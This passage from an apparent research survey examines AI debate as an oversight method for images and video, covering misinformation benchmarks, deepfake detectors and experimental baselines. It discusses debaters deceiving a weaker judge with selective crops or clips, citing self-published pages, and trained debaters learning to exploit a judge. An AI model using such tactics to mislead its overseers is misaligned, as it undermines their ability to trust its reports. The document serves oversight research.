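For the last row, a small trained model takes an initial answer and predicts how likely each of the seven possible combinations is to succeed and how many tokens it would use. It discards combinations that seem unlikely to succeed and any that would clearly do better with something added. From the rest, it picks the one predicted to use the fewest tokens. To train it, Fan and colleagues ran a debate with every combination on each of 500 other image questions, 3,500 debates in all. Video takes many more tokens than photographs. On one collection, exchanging only clips took about 110,000 tokens per question.

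Adding crops to text raised accuracy by 8.7 points and reduced the number of tokens, because a crop can replace a long description and the debates needed fewer rounds. When Fan and colleagues sent only a region's coordinates, accuracy fell substantially. So a VLM seems to benefit more from seeing a detail than from being given its coordinates, even when it has the whole image. This supports letting debaters show a judge enlarged crops instead of only marking a box. But these models were not competing for a judge's verdict, and a debater that was could mislead the judge with a genuine crop that leaves out relevant evidence.

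## Disputes over whether an image is real and what it shows

When debaters disagree about how many people are in a photograph, the judge can look for the answer in the photograph. Looking may not help if they disagree about whether the photograph is real or what it is evidence of. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street with the caption "Porto, last week", and a debater calls the post misleading. The debater could have any of three reasons:

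- Someone altered the photograph or generated it with AI.
- The photograph is genuine but shows another city or another year.
- The photograph and caption are accurate, but the person who posted them wanted to suggest something false, such as that saboteurs caused the flood.

Each reason calls for evidence from outside the image. The judge can't see a skilful edit, so the debaters may need the original camera file or an earlier copy. A photograph of a street rarely shows when it was taken, so they may need weather records or other pages with the same photograph. Intent isn't visible, and the best evidence for it may be the person's other posts.

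Knowing whether an image is AI-generated doesn't settle whether what it shows is true, because an AI-generated picture can illustrate a real event and a genuine photograph can accompany a false story. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of 10,174 images in which a model must decide whether the situation shown is factual, however the image was made. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 was right 75.9% of the time, averaged over factual and false images, but it gave both a correct verdict and sufficient evidence for only 3.7% of the images. With tools for searching the web and finding matching images, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, and the share of images with both a correct verdict and sufficient evidence rose to 50.5%.

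Searching therefore hardly improved GPT-5.5's verdicts, but it gave anyone checking them much more evidence. That evidence has to match the exact situation. For one image of a museum, the model had to find out whether the museum had opened or was still under construction, so a page about the right building could still be about the wrong year. Another model graded whether the evidence was sufficient, and its mistakes would affect these figures.

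### Why genuine quotations are no longer enough

Debate depends on evidence that cannot be false, and in these disputes a software check on a crop or quotation doesn't guarantee that. The check can confirm that a crop matches the original image even if that image was generated, and that quoted words appear on the page even if they are untrue.

The judge may also never reach a fact it can check itself, unlike in the game of counting primes. In a dispute over the flood photograph, one debater cites a news page, the other questions it, and the first debater cites a second page to support it. Each page needs support from another unless the judge already trusts one of them. A debater with internet access could also publish a page and later cite it.

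The debaters could search in different places, which would make them less likely to rely on the same false page. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a system for checking written claims, one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. If they can't agree, a judge reads the debate and everything they retrieved. Searching separately helps less when the documents in both places contain the same error, copied from a single source.

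Debate doesn't reliably filter out false information once a participant has it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on text-based consensus debates in which some models had received false information. With one misinformed model, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote, and on ethics questions it scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower. The misinformed model disagreed more often than the others, which gave it more chances to change their answers, but it wasn't unusually persuasive. Debate did better than voting only when most models were misinformed. Even an opponent that spotted a false source would need a way to show the judge that the source is wrong.

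### MAD-Sherlock

Lakara, Channing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-Sherlock*, use debate to detect genuine photographs with misleading captions. It is a consensus debate and works as follows:

1. A reverse image search finds up to three web pages that contain the photograph.
2. A language model summarises the text of those pages. The system leaves out pages that aren't in English.
3. Each VLM reads the summary, looks at the photograph and caption, and decides whether the pair is misinformation.
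4. The VLMs take turns responding to each other's reasoning. The prompt tells them to point out errors about time, place or people, and not to agree without a reason.
5. The debate ends when they agree or after three rounds.

With GPT-4o, the system was 90.8% accurate on NewsCLIPpings, where researchers swapped photographs between news stories. It scored 85.2% on VERITE and 83.8% on MMFakeBench, which include other kinds of misleading image-text pairs. The table shows how much the search and the debate each contributed on NewsCLIPpings.

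| GPT-4o setup | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One model, no search | 70.7 |
| One model with search | 86.0 |
| Debate, no search | 90.2 |
| Debate with search | 90.8 |

The search added only 0.6 points once the models were debating. With it, they caught 99.0% of misleading pairs, up from 90.1%, but the precision figures imply that false alarms on accurate pairs also rose, from about 10% to 17%.

Debate did surprisingly well with no outside evidence. Some of the stories are more than a decade old and come from large news outlets, so GPT-4o may have memorized them in training. Lakara and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4o's broad knowledge explains why it gained less from the search than LLaVA, which improved from 77.1% to 86.2%. If so, the search would matter more for recent events. Lakara and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the benefit of debate may come from combining several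 answers. Comparing debate with a majority vote would show how much.

They also tried a format closer to debate as oversight, in which the models kept fixed positions and a judge decided from the transcript alone. With LLaVA, this format was 66.7% accurate, the lowest of those they tested. They attribute the result to the fixed positions, which they say confused the models, but the judge also couldn't see the photograph or the retrieved pages. Because the experiment changed both at once, it can't show which one lowered the accuracy.

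Lakara and colleagues report that models argue better when they believe their opponent is human, but the evidence is weak. LLaVA's accuracy was 77.1% when it believed it was debating a human and 75.2% when it believed it was debating an AI. The precision and recall reported with the 75.2% figure would imply an accuracy of about 57% on a test set with equal numbers of accurate and misleading pairs, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

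In a small study, participants judged ten pairs, read the system's explanations and then revised their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%. The system was right on eight of the ten, so participants would have done slightly better by always following it. The study therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped people recognise the system's mistakes.

MAD-Sherlock also assumes the answer to one of the three questions. Its prompt states that the image is real and has not been digitally altered. This is true of the images in NewsCLIPpings, but a model that assumes the same of a generated photograph will not argue that the photograph is fake, which would be the most useful argument. The system also cannot verify the articles it retrieves, as Lakara and colleagues point out.

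### A sceptic and a supporter

Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, describe a debate with more formal rules for citing evidence. Before it begins, a model gathers evidence about the text and the image separately, using tools such as web search and image analysis. It plans its searches with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that chose pixels in the digit game. For each part, it returns a verdict, a confidence and a collection of evidence. The debate then proceeds as follows:

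1. The sceptic, which tries to refute the claim, picks one of four verdicts: everything is real, the text is fake, the image is fake, or both are fake. It states a confidence between 0 and 1, explains its reasoning and cites items from the evidence.
2. The supporter, which tries to verify the claim, does the same.
3. The system reduces the confidence of any turn that cites nothing new.
4. They continue until they agree on a verdict or run out of rounds.
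5. A judge reads the debate and the collected evidence, and gives a verdict with its own confidence.
6. If the judge's confidence is high enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the system combines the verdicts from before the debate.

The rule for repeated evidence is

adjusted confidence = *κ* × stated confidence,

where *κ* is 1 if the turn cites at least one item that the same debater hasn't cited before. Otherwise *κ* is a penalty *π* between 0 and 1. Sagar and colleagues do not give the value of *π*.

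The table applies the rule to the flood photograph. All of the numbers are invented, including a penalty of 0.6.

| Turn | Verdict | Evidence cited | Stated confidence | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, round 1 | Text is fake | A 2019 page with the same photograph | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Supporter, round 1 | Real | A report of floods in Porto last week | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sceptic, round 2 | Text is fake | The 2019 page again | 0.90 | 0.54 |
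| Supporter, round 2 | Real | The flood report and a picture of similar paving in Porto | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The sceptic is right, because a photograph that was online in 2019 can't show last week's flood. Neither of the supporter's pieces of evidence refutes this. But the sceptic has only one piece of evidence, so as soon as it repeats the point, its adjusted confidence falls below the supporter's.

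The rule discourages debaters from trying to win by repetition, which is useful when judges give too much weight to repeated text, but it rewards new evidence whether or not it matters. A debater can avoid the penalty by adding one irrelevant item to a list of old ones, or by citing something that only its opponent has cited. This may do little harm, because the judge reads the arguments and doesn't have to follow the adjusted numbers. A better rule might exempt evidence from the penalty if the opponent hasn't answered it, although someone would have to decide what counts as an answer.

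The system was 82% accurate on MMFakeBench and 55% accurate on DGM4, a collection that includes images with small edits to faces. Sagar and colleagues did not test it without the debate, so these figures don't show whether the debate helped.

### Adding a deepfake detector

A deepfake detector is a program that looks for traces of editing or generation in an image. When Sagar and colleagues added a detector's verdict and confidence as outside evidence available to the search, both debaters and the judge, accuracy fell from 82% to 76% on MMFakeBench and from 55% to 51% on DGM4.

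One reason is that the detector only checks whether the image is genuine. Most of the false claims in MMFakeBench involve misleading text or context, so a detector can correctly report that a photograph is genuine and still make a false caption look more credible.

Detectors were also poor at telling whether these images were real. In one case, someone had swapped a face so well that the detector classified the image as real with high confidence, and the system then stopped examining it early. Both debaters cited the detector's verdict and neither questioned it, so the debate didn't correct the error, and the judge ruled that the claim was real.

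A judge that knew the detector's error rates could give its verdict the right weight:

odds of real after the verdict = odds before × P(detector reports real | real) / P(detector reports real | fake).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector labels 85% of genuine images and 75% of altered ones "real". If the judge started with even odds, that label should raise its estimate that the image is genuine to only 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.75) = 53%, whatever confidence the detector reports. The result from Sagar and colleagues is therefore evidence against giving debaters a weak detector without its error rates, but it doesn't rule out that a better detector would help.

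For some altered images, a detector may be the only way to reveal the editing. *The Coherence Trap* describes a collection of edited images with captions that a model wrote to match them, so comparing an image with its caption does not reveal the editing. A system trained to look for traces of editing averaged 88.2% accuracy across different parts of the collection.

### Misleading pairs that look consistent

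Judging intent is harder still, because an image and its caption can mislead without containing an obvious falsehood. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, tested this with 12,000 image-caption pairs, each accompanied by a trustworthy article about the event. They had GPT-4o play news creators with a stated aim, such as undermining trust in public health. They then slightly or substantially changed either the caption or the image to serve that aim. Other pairs contained harmless changes.

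The table shows how often five of the 14 models recognised subtly misleading changes and how often they accepted a harmless change to the image. The models could compare the image with the article.

| Model | Misleading caption caught (%) | Misleading image caught (%) | Harmless image accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 53.3 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 | 50.3 | 81.9 |
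| o4-mini | 72.4 | 46.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8 | 21.3 | 94.6 |

Even the strong models missed about half of the subtly misleading images and rejected about a fifth of the harmless ones. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.2% of a sample of altered images, but the annotators could compare each one with the original.

GPT-4o-mini caught 36.8% of the subtly misleading captions when it saw only the caption and the article, but 18.8% when it also saw the photograph. The photograph fitted the caption, which seems to have distracted the model from the caption's conflict with the article. In a debate, a dishonest side could likewise mislead a weak judge with a genuine photograph that fits its story.

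An assurance or warning in the prompt can also change the verdict. When the prompt presented misleading pairs as reliable, GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 29.3%. When the prompt instead warned of intentional distortion, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on harmless pairs fell from 95.9% to 3.4%. A model may treat the prompt as an instruction, so the same words from a debater might have less effect. Other experiments suggest that VLMs are easily swayed by text. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports that persuasive false text reduced the performance of 11 models by an average of 48.2%.

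Wu and colleagues knew the intent behind each pair because they had specified it, but nobody has such a label in a real dispute. Someone who posts an old flood photograph may be lying or may have copied the wrong file, and the image and caption would be identical in both cases. Debaters would probably do better to argue about what a typical reader would conclude from the post, which an experimenter could at least measure by asking readers.

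### Frames, clips and time stamps

Debaters can show more from a video than from a single image, but they can also leave more out. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, so a judge may need the debaters to point out the important moments. They could show a single frame or a short clip, or give a time stamp. Software can check each of these against the video, just as it can check a crop against the full image.

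A single frame often can't show what someone is doing. In an example from *VideoAgent* (2024), the question is why a man holds up a cup while talking to friends. One frame shows the cup but not that he is holding it, so the system has to look for another frame.

A clip can show an action but leave out its cause. Suppose a video shows one man punching another, who then pushes him away. If a debater's clip begins just before the push, the man who was defending himself looks like the attacker, although every frame is genuine. Joining two distant moments can also falsely suggest that they are connected. To limit such misleading edits, the rules could require continuous clips with visible time stamps and let the opponent extend any clip in either direction. The opponent would still have to notice what was missing, and extending the clip would not help if the recording itself began after the punch.

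Time stamps are useful for disputes about counting. *Active Video Perception* (2025) includes a question about how many three-point shots players had made by a certain moment in a basketball broadcast. The system sampled one frame every two seconds at low resolution, overlooked a shot made 20 seconds into the video, and confidently answered two instead of three. An opponent could have given the judge the time of that shot, and the judge would have needed to watch only a few seconds of video to check it.

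An experimenter should also record which parts of a video the judge watched. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test that logs the time of every frame a model received before answering and compares these times with the parts of the video that contain the evidence. In a debate, such a log would help distinguish a judge that never saw the decisive moment from one that saw it and misunderstood it.

A few systems already use debate or something like it on video. In *DVAR* (2026), one agent argues that an AI generator caused each suspicious trace in a video, another argues for a natural cause, and the system records the extra assumptions each explanation needs. For example, if a ring disappears for a moment, one side might blame the generator and the other motion blur. A judge could then ask whether anything else in that part of the video is blurred.

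*Cognitive Inception* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two sceptics instead of two opponents. One watches the video and lists reasons to think it is AI-generated. The other receives only the written reasons and marks each as valid, invalid or undecided. If a reason is undecided, the first sceptic looks for more evidence. The system calls the video AI-generated if enough reasons are marked valid.

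On a difficult set of videos, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59% to 74%. It recognised 56% of the generated videos, up from 19%, while its accuracy on real videos fell from 99% to 92%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, overall accuracy rose only from 62% to 64%, and accuracy on real videos fell from 98% to 58%. The second sceptic is much like a blind judge. Nobody argues that the video is real, which may be why the weaker model rejected so many real videos.

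*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) comes closest to the courtroom form of debate. Models trained as prosecution and defence argue about whether a video is a scam before a judge also trained on debates. The system checks quotations and references to frames, and the researchers test whether misleading arguments about genuine evidence can sway the models. No experiment appears to have compared debate with consultancy on video before a weaker judge.

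No debate experiment on audio turned up either. A debater could play a clip or quote a transcript, but both are easy to cut misleadingly. For example, a debater could take "the dam is safe" from an engineer's statement "I would never tell you the dam is safe", and a software check would confirm that the quoted words are in the recording. A transcript also loses tone and may assign a sentence to the wrong speaker. In conversations, overlapping voices make synthetic speech harder to detect, according to *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake* (2026). If only one voice is fake, a debater could play a genuine passage from another speaker as evidence that the whole recording is real.

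## How to measure whether debate about images helps

If a judge answers 75% of a set of image questions correctly after hearing debates, the debates may not have helped much. The judge might have guessed most of the answers from the questions alone, or done just as well with a plain description of each image. To measure how much the debates helped, an experimenter has to ask the same judge the same questions under several other conditions.

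### What to compare debate with

The table lists five conditions to compare with debate. If debate does better than one of them, the explanation in the last column of that row can't account for the whole result.

| Condition | What it involves | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge alone | The judge gets only the question and the answer options | The judge already knew or could guess the answer |
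| Judge alone with the image | The judge also sees the image | The judge could have found the answer by looking |
| Descriptions only | The judge reads both debaters' descriptions and answers, but no arguments | The information about the image helped, not the arguments |
| Consultancy | The judge hears one model's case | Advice from a single model would have helped as much |
| Majority vote at equal cost | One model answers many times and the most common answer wins | The extra computation would have helped as much without a debate |

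In the sighted condition, the judge answers with the image but without a debate. If the judge also sees the image during the debate, the debate helps only if it raises accuracy above the sighted score. If the judge doesn't see the image during the debate, the sighted score shows roughly how much the judge could gain from a perfect description of the image. A text-only judge can't be tested with the image, so the experimenter could instead test a VLM built on the same language model.

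The descriptions-only condition needs descriptions that don't already contain an argument. A procedure from *See2Think* (2026), a study of how models use visual information while reasoning, would work here. One model sees the image and the question and describes everything relevant without answering. A second model then answers from the description.

Experimenters can make consultancy easier or harder for debate to beat. Elasky and colleagues consider open consultancy the cleaner baseline, because nobody forces the consultant to defend a falsehood. In the text experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, debate beat a single consultant by nine points. The lead fell to five points when the researchers ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's confidence, and to two when the judge read both cases side by side.

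Debate should be compared with a majority vote that uses about as much compute as the whole debate. Adhikari and Lapata's design uses nine model calls per question: two initial answers, two descriptions, four arguments and one verdict. A vote among nine answers from the better debater is roughly equivalent, although tokens are a better measure than calls because calls differ in length. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that debate did no better on text reasoning tasks than a vote with the same number of responses. On images, Fan and colleagues' consensus debates beat a vote of five while using fewer tokens. Voting can't replace oversight, though, because if a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that answer will win every vote.

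Another useful test would be to run the debates without showing the debaters the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. All the frontier models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details, on average more than 60% of the time. Two such models could debate an image that neither had received. If judge accuracy hardly falls when the debaters can't see the image, the arguments they made when they could see it contributed little information from the image.

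### Questions that can be answered without the image

A model can answer some questions about images with little or no use of the image. One question in a widely used collection is about the colour of a toilet, and a model that guesses "white" is right. Another is about the number of stages in a mosquito's development, which a model can give without the diagram.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how often GPT-4o could answer multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images or videos. It got 46.6% right on VideoMME, 44.8% on CV-Bench and 52.3% on MMMU. Kenton and colleagues used questions from MMMU in their debates, as did Adhikari and Lapata.

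The problem is probably worse when there are only two options, as in Kenton and colleagues' version of MMMU. Suppose GPT-4o knew the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.523,

which makes *k* about 36%. With two options, the same knowledge would give a score of 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could see the images, scored 71% on the two-option questions. These are different models and somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the experiment may have tested knowledge much more than sight, and it did not include a judge without the image.

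Newer models show the same pattern. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six collections of questions about images and video, and found that without the images or video, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, excludes questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still correctly answered 48% of its questions without the images.

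A model can also exploit patterns in the answers. Brown and colleagues found that the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, is "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether a book or another object is closer, and the book is closer in 60 of them. To measure how much a model could learn from these patterns, the researchers trained a text-only model on four-fifths of the test questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every question. Its score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, but did not rise on MMMU, where success without the images seems to come mostly from knowledge.

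A judge trained on debates could improve by learning patterns in the questions and answers, and the improvement would look like a benefit of debate. In an extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. An experimenter who trains a judge on debates should therefore train another copy on the same questions and answers without the debates.

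*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) reports that on one set of questions about traffic videos, VLMs were more accurate without the video, averaging 53.25%, than with it, averaging 48.64%. On three other sets, the video raised accuracy by between 3 and 16 points.

Questions can be much harder to guess without the image or video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks that models answer in their own words. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. Most of its successes seem to have been lucky guesses between two possibilities. In another case, the question narrowed the possible answers by asking what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model suggested a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris, then invented broken logs and uprooted trees as evidence.

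The wording of the instructions affects the blind score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it usually did worse than when they asked the question as though the image were there. A blind judge in a debate is told that it can't see the image, so the fairest baseline also tells the model that the image is missing and asks it to guess. But an experimenter who wants to know how many questions need the image should also ask them as though the image were there, because the instruction to guess will make that number look too high.

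### What filters remove

*DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, describes a cleaned collection built from 33 datasets. The researchers asked 27 small VLMs every question without its image and removed the questions that too many models answered correctly. This removed 54% of all questions. The share was 72% for general questions about images, 48% for both charts and mathematics, 42% for counting and 19% for spatial reasoning.

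These figures overstate how many questions a single blind model could answer. Nearly all the general questions come from VQA-v2, where the filter removed a question if any of the 27 models answered it correctly. For four-option questions in MMMU-Pro, it removed a question if seven or more models did. If all 27 guessed at random, the filter would remove about 53% of those four-option questions, even if every question required the image.

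Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. The table shows the MMMU-Pro results as percentages.

| Model | Without images, all 1,730 questions | With images, all 1,730 questions | With images, 428 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

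The filter reversed the order of the bottom two models, but the difference between them on 428 questions is too small to mean much. Here too, the filter removed many questions because models guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, it would remove 58% of the questions, and with two options it would remove 87.5%.

The filter also lowers the scores of the models used to build it, because it keeps only the questions they answered incorrectly without the images. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating scores on the filtered questions as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models not used in the filtering.

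Repeated attempts separate knowledge from luck better than a single attempt does. *CaptionQA* (2025), which tests whether a caption can stand in for an image, asked a text-only model each question ten times, reordering the options each time, and removed the question if the model's accuracy exceeded a threshold slightly above chance. *See2Think* similarly removes a question if a model answers it correctly from a description in at least three of five attempts. A model guessing at random would meet that standard on about 10% of four-option questions but on half of two-option questions.

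A filter should also do better than removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues tested this by removing 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules about common answers. Before filtering, a model trained on similar questions scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without it, a gap of 12.4 points. The filter widened the gap to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average.

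Filtering out questions the judge can answer without help can also make debate look more useful than it is. Suppose the experimenter drops every two-option question that the judge answered correctly alone. The judge's score on the remaining questions is then 0%, and guessing again would raise it to about 50%, which could be mistaken for an effect of debate. The experimenter should instead filter with a different model, then measure the judge's blind accuracy again on the remaining questions. It would be better still to keep all the questions and report results separately for those the judge answered correctly alone and those it didn't, because the first group shows how often debate changes a right answer to a wrong one.

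### How much of the gap debate closes

For a blind judge, one useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that debate achieves:

gap closed = (accuracy after debate − blind accuracy) / (sighted accuracy − blind accuracy).

Suppose the judge scores 65% blind, 85% with the image and 75% after a debate. Debate has closed (75 − 65)/(85 − 65), or half, of the gap between the blind score and the score with the image. An experimenter who skipped the blind test and assumed the judge would score 50% by guessing would calculate (75 − 50)/(85 − 50) = 71%. That figure is too high because it credits debate with the 15 points above 50% that the judge scores without it.

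If the same judge scored 72% from the descriptions alone, the descriptions would account for seven of the ten points gained and the arguments for only three. Giving the judge a good caption would then be nearly as effective as a debate and would take less compute.

The measure assumes that the judge does better with the image than without it. On the traffic videos where VLMs did better without seeing them, the denominator would be negative and the result meaningless. Debate can also close more than 100% of the gap if the debaters know things that the judge wouldn't recognise even with the image. When the gap is small, a shift of a point or two in any of the three scores can change the result a lot, so reports should always give all three scores alongside the result.

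### Testing only on disagreements

Adhikari and Lapata held debates only on questions where two models disagreed. This saves computation, but it makes the effect look larger than it would be across a whole test. Debate raised accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL's disagreements from 55.0% to 60.5%. If two models disagreed on 30% of a test's questions, this 5.5-point gain would add 0.30 × 5.5 = 1.65 points to accuracy on the whole test.

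Judging by the number of debates in their study, an average pair of models disagreed on about 28% of the questions in MME, 50% in MathVista and 59% in MMMU. The same improvement per debate would therefore add about twice as much to overall accuracy on MMMU as on MME.

Models debate only the questions they disagree on, so debate can't correct an error when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models agree on 70 of 100 questions and are right on 63 of them. Of the other 30, the better model gets 16.5 right on average, and the judge gets 18.15 right after debates. Debate raises overall accuracy from the better model's 79.5% to 81.15%, but even a perfect judge would leave the seven shared errors uncorrected. If the models are copies, or learned from similar data, they are likely to share more errors.

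To check for errors the models share, an experimenter could also hold debates on a random sample of questions where the models agree, with one model assigned to argue for a different answer. That answer would usually be wrong, so these debates would also show how often debate overturns a right answer.

### How many questions are enough

If a judge is right on a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

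1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Kenton and colleagues used 128 image questions. At 70% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 78%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 questions. In the example above, where debate closes half of the gap, a score of 75% on 128 questions has a margin of 7.5 points. That margin alone means debate could be closing anywhere from about 12% to 88% of the gap.

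Comparing two conditions on the same questions gives a more precise result, because only questions where the verdicts differ affect the comparison. Suppose debate corrects 16 of the judge's answers and overturns 8 right ones. On 128 questions, accuracy rises by about 6 percentage points. If debate made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would still occur about 15% of the time. With four times as many questions and the same rates, the split would be 64 to 32, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

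A large number of questions can make a result look more precise than it is if many of them share an image. *CaptionQA* has about 50 questions per image, so 5,000 of its questions would cover only about 100 images. A debater that misreads one image may get all 50 questions about it wrong. An experimenter should therefore calculate the margin of error from the variation between images.

Experiments with people have the same problem. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one scientific claim also helped people judge a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that carries over. But the p-value was 1.0, so the rise isn't evidence of an effect.

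Filtering widens the margin of error because it leaves fewer questions. The margin on a score of 70% is about 2 points for all 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, but more than 4 for the 428 that Asadi and colleagues kept. Experimenters who plan to filter need to start with a much larger set.

### Wrong labels and familiar images

A test's answer key is sometimes wrong. *DatBench* took the questions that all 27 models had failed and had GPT-5.2 check each one against its image. It then removed the questions that GPT-5.2 judged mislabelled, ambiguous or impossible to answer at the image's resolution. This removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, 7.2% of MathVision, 4.8% of MathVista and almost half of a set about video monitoring.

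These error rates are approximate. GPT-5.2 was prompted to reject a label when in doubt, which would make the figures too high. But the check skipped every question where at least one model's answer matched the label, so it would have missed any wrong labels among those questions.

In a two-option test, a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like a mistake. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the other option is right in each case, the measured difference between two protocols is (1 − 2*e*) times the true difference. A true advantage of 10 points for debate would look like 9 points with 5% wrong labels and about 5 points with 24%. If neither option is right, the verdict doesn't measure anything.

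Ambiguous questions probably distort the results more in disagreement sets. Two models that both see an image clearly may still disagree about whether a person on a poster counts as a person, so ambiguous questions will reach debate more often than clear ones. Having people check the labels in the disagreement set, without knowing the verdicts, would be a good use of limited time.

Models may also have seen the test images and answers during training, since most of these collections are public. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a dataset's name made models significantly more accurate. This suggests the models had learned something about the dataset, though not necessarily the individual answers.

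The blind test detects when a judge has memorized the answers, but not when the debaters have. Debaters that have memorized an answer can invent visual evidence for it, and the judge will then appear to have learned from their description. New, unpublished photographs would avoid this problem. Another approach is to edit a familiar image so that the answer changes, for example by removing one of seven people. A debater that still argues for seven is relying on memory or hasn't looked carefully.

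### When model judges stand in for people

Most experiments use a model as the judge because people are slow and expensive, but the results don't reliably carry over to human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on text, debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on models. Combining people's answers in a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, whereas no method of combining judges significantly improved the models' accuracy.

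If a model judge tends to agree with whoever is speaking, debate can look better than it is. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4 Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. This bias lowers the score for consultancy and so increases debate's apparent advantage. They therefore trained their judge on human verdicts, which made it more accurate and better at estimating its own confidence.

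Using models as judges could also make debate look less helpful than it is. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. If so, a judge's score without help is closer to the best it could achieve than its score after a debate.

No study appears to have compared people and VLMs as judges of the same debates about images. Carro and colleagues used a design that would suit this comparison. They recorded each judge's answer and confidence before the debate and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief, so they could count how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment. In an image version, some judges could see the photograph before the debate and others could rely on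 the debaters alone.

### Prompted debaters and trained debaters

In debates about text, Kenton and colleagues found that every model they tested was more persuasive when assigned the right answer. This could mean the truth is easier to defend, as the case for debate requires, or that models trained to be honest are bad at lying. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. The researchers suggested repeating it with models trained only to be helpful, and noted that debate is itself supposed to produce honesty.

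Carro and colleagues had to add a rule that each debater stay consistent with a broader true or false position on the topic. Because the models were trained to be truthful, the debater with the false claim might otherwise have used ambiguous language to move towards the true one, until both were saying much the same thing. Without such a rule, an experimenter should count how often the dishonest debater concedes, because a judge needs little skill to decide those debates correctly.

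Honesty training may be less of an obstacle with images. Models already describe pictures they have never received, so a VLM can produce a fluent false description without intending to deceive.

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Adhikari and Lapata trained their debaters to win, so their results show how debate works with models that are only following a prompt. Kenton and colleagues regarded picking the most persuasive of several drafts as a partial substitute for training. It did not help the judge, which they called a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

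An experiment on text by Arnesen and colleagues shows why the effects of training need a separate test. As their debater was trained to win, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and it quoted 96% more words from the story. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge quoted about 70% less than before training, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first.

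The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used as a judge in training. The correlation between win rates with the original judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants had partly learned to exploit one particular judge. However, Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

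In a similar experiment on images, researchers would save several versions of the debaters during training and test each one on new images, with both the original judge and one not used in training. People who can see the images should check a sample of each version's descriptions. If later versions win more often but describe the images less accurately, the debaters are learning to deceive the judge. The verdicts alone would not reveal this if the judge can't see the images.
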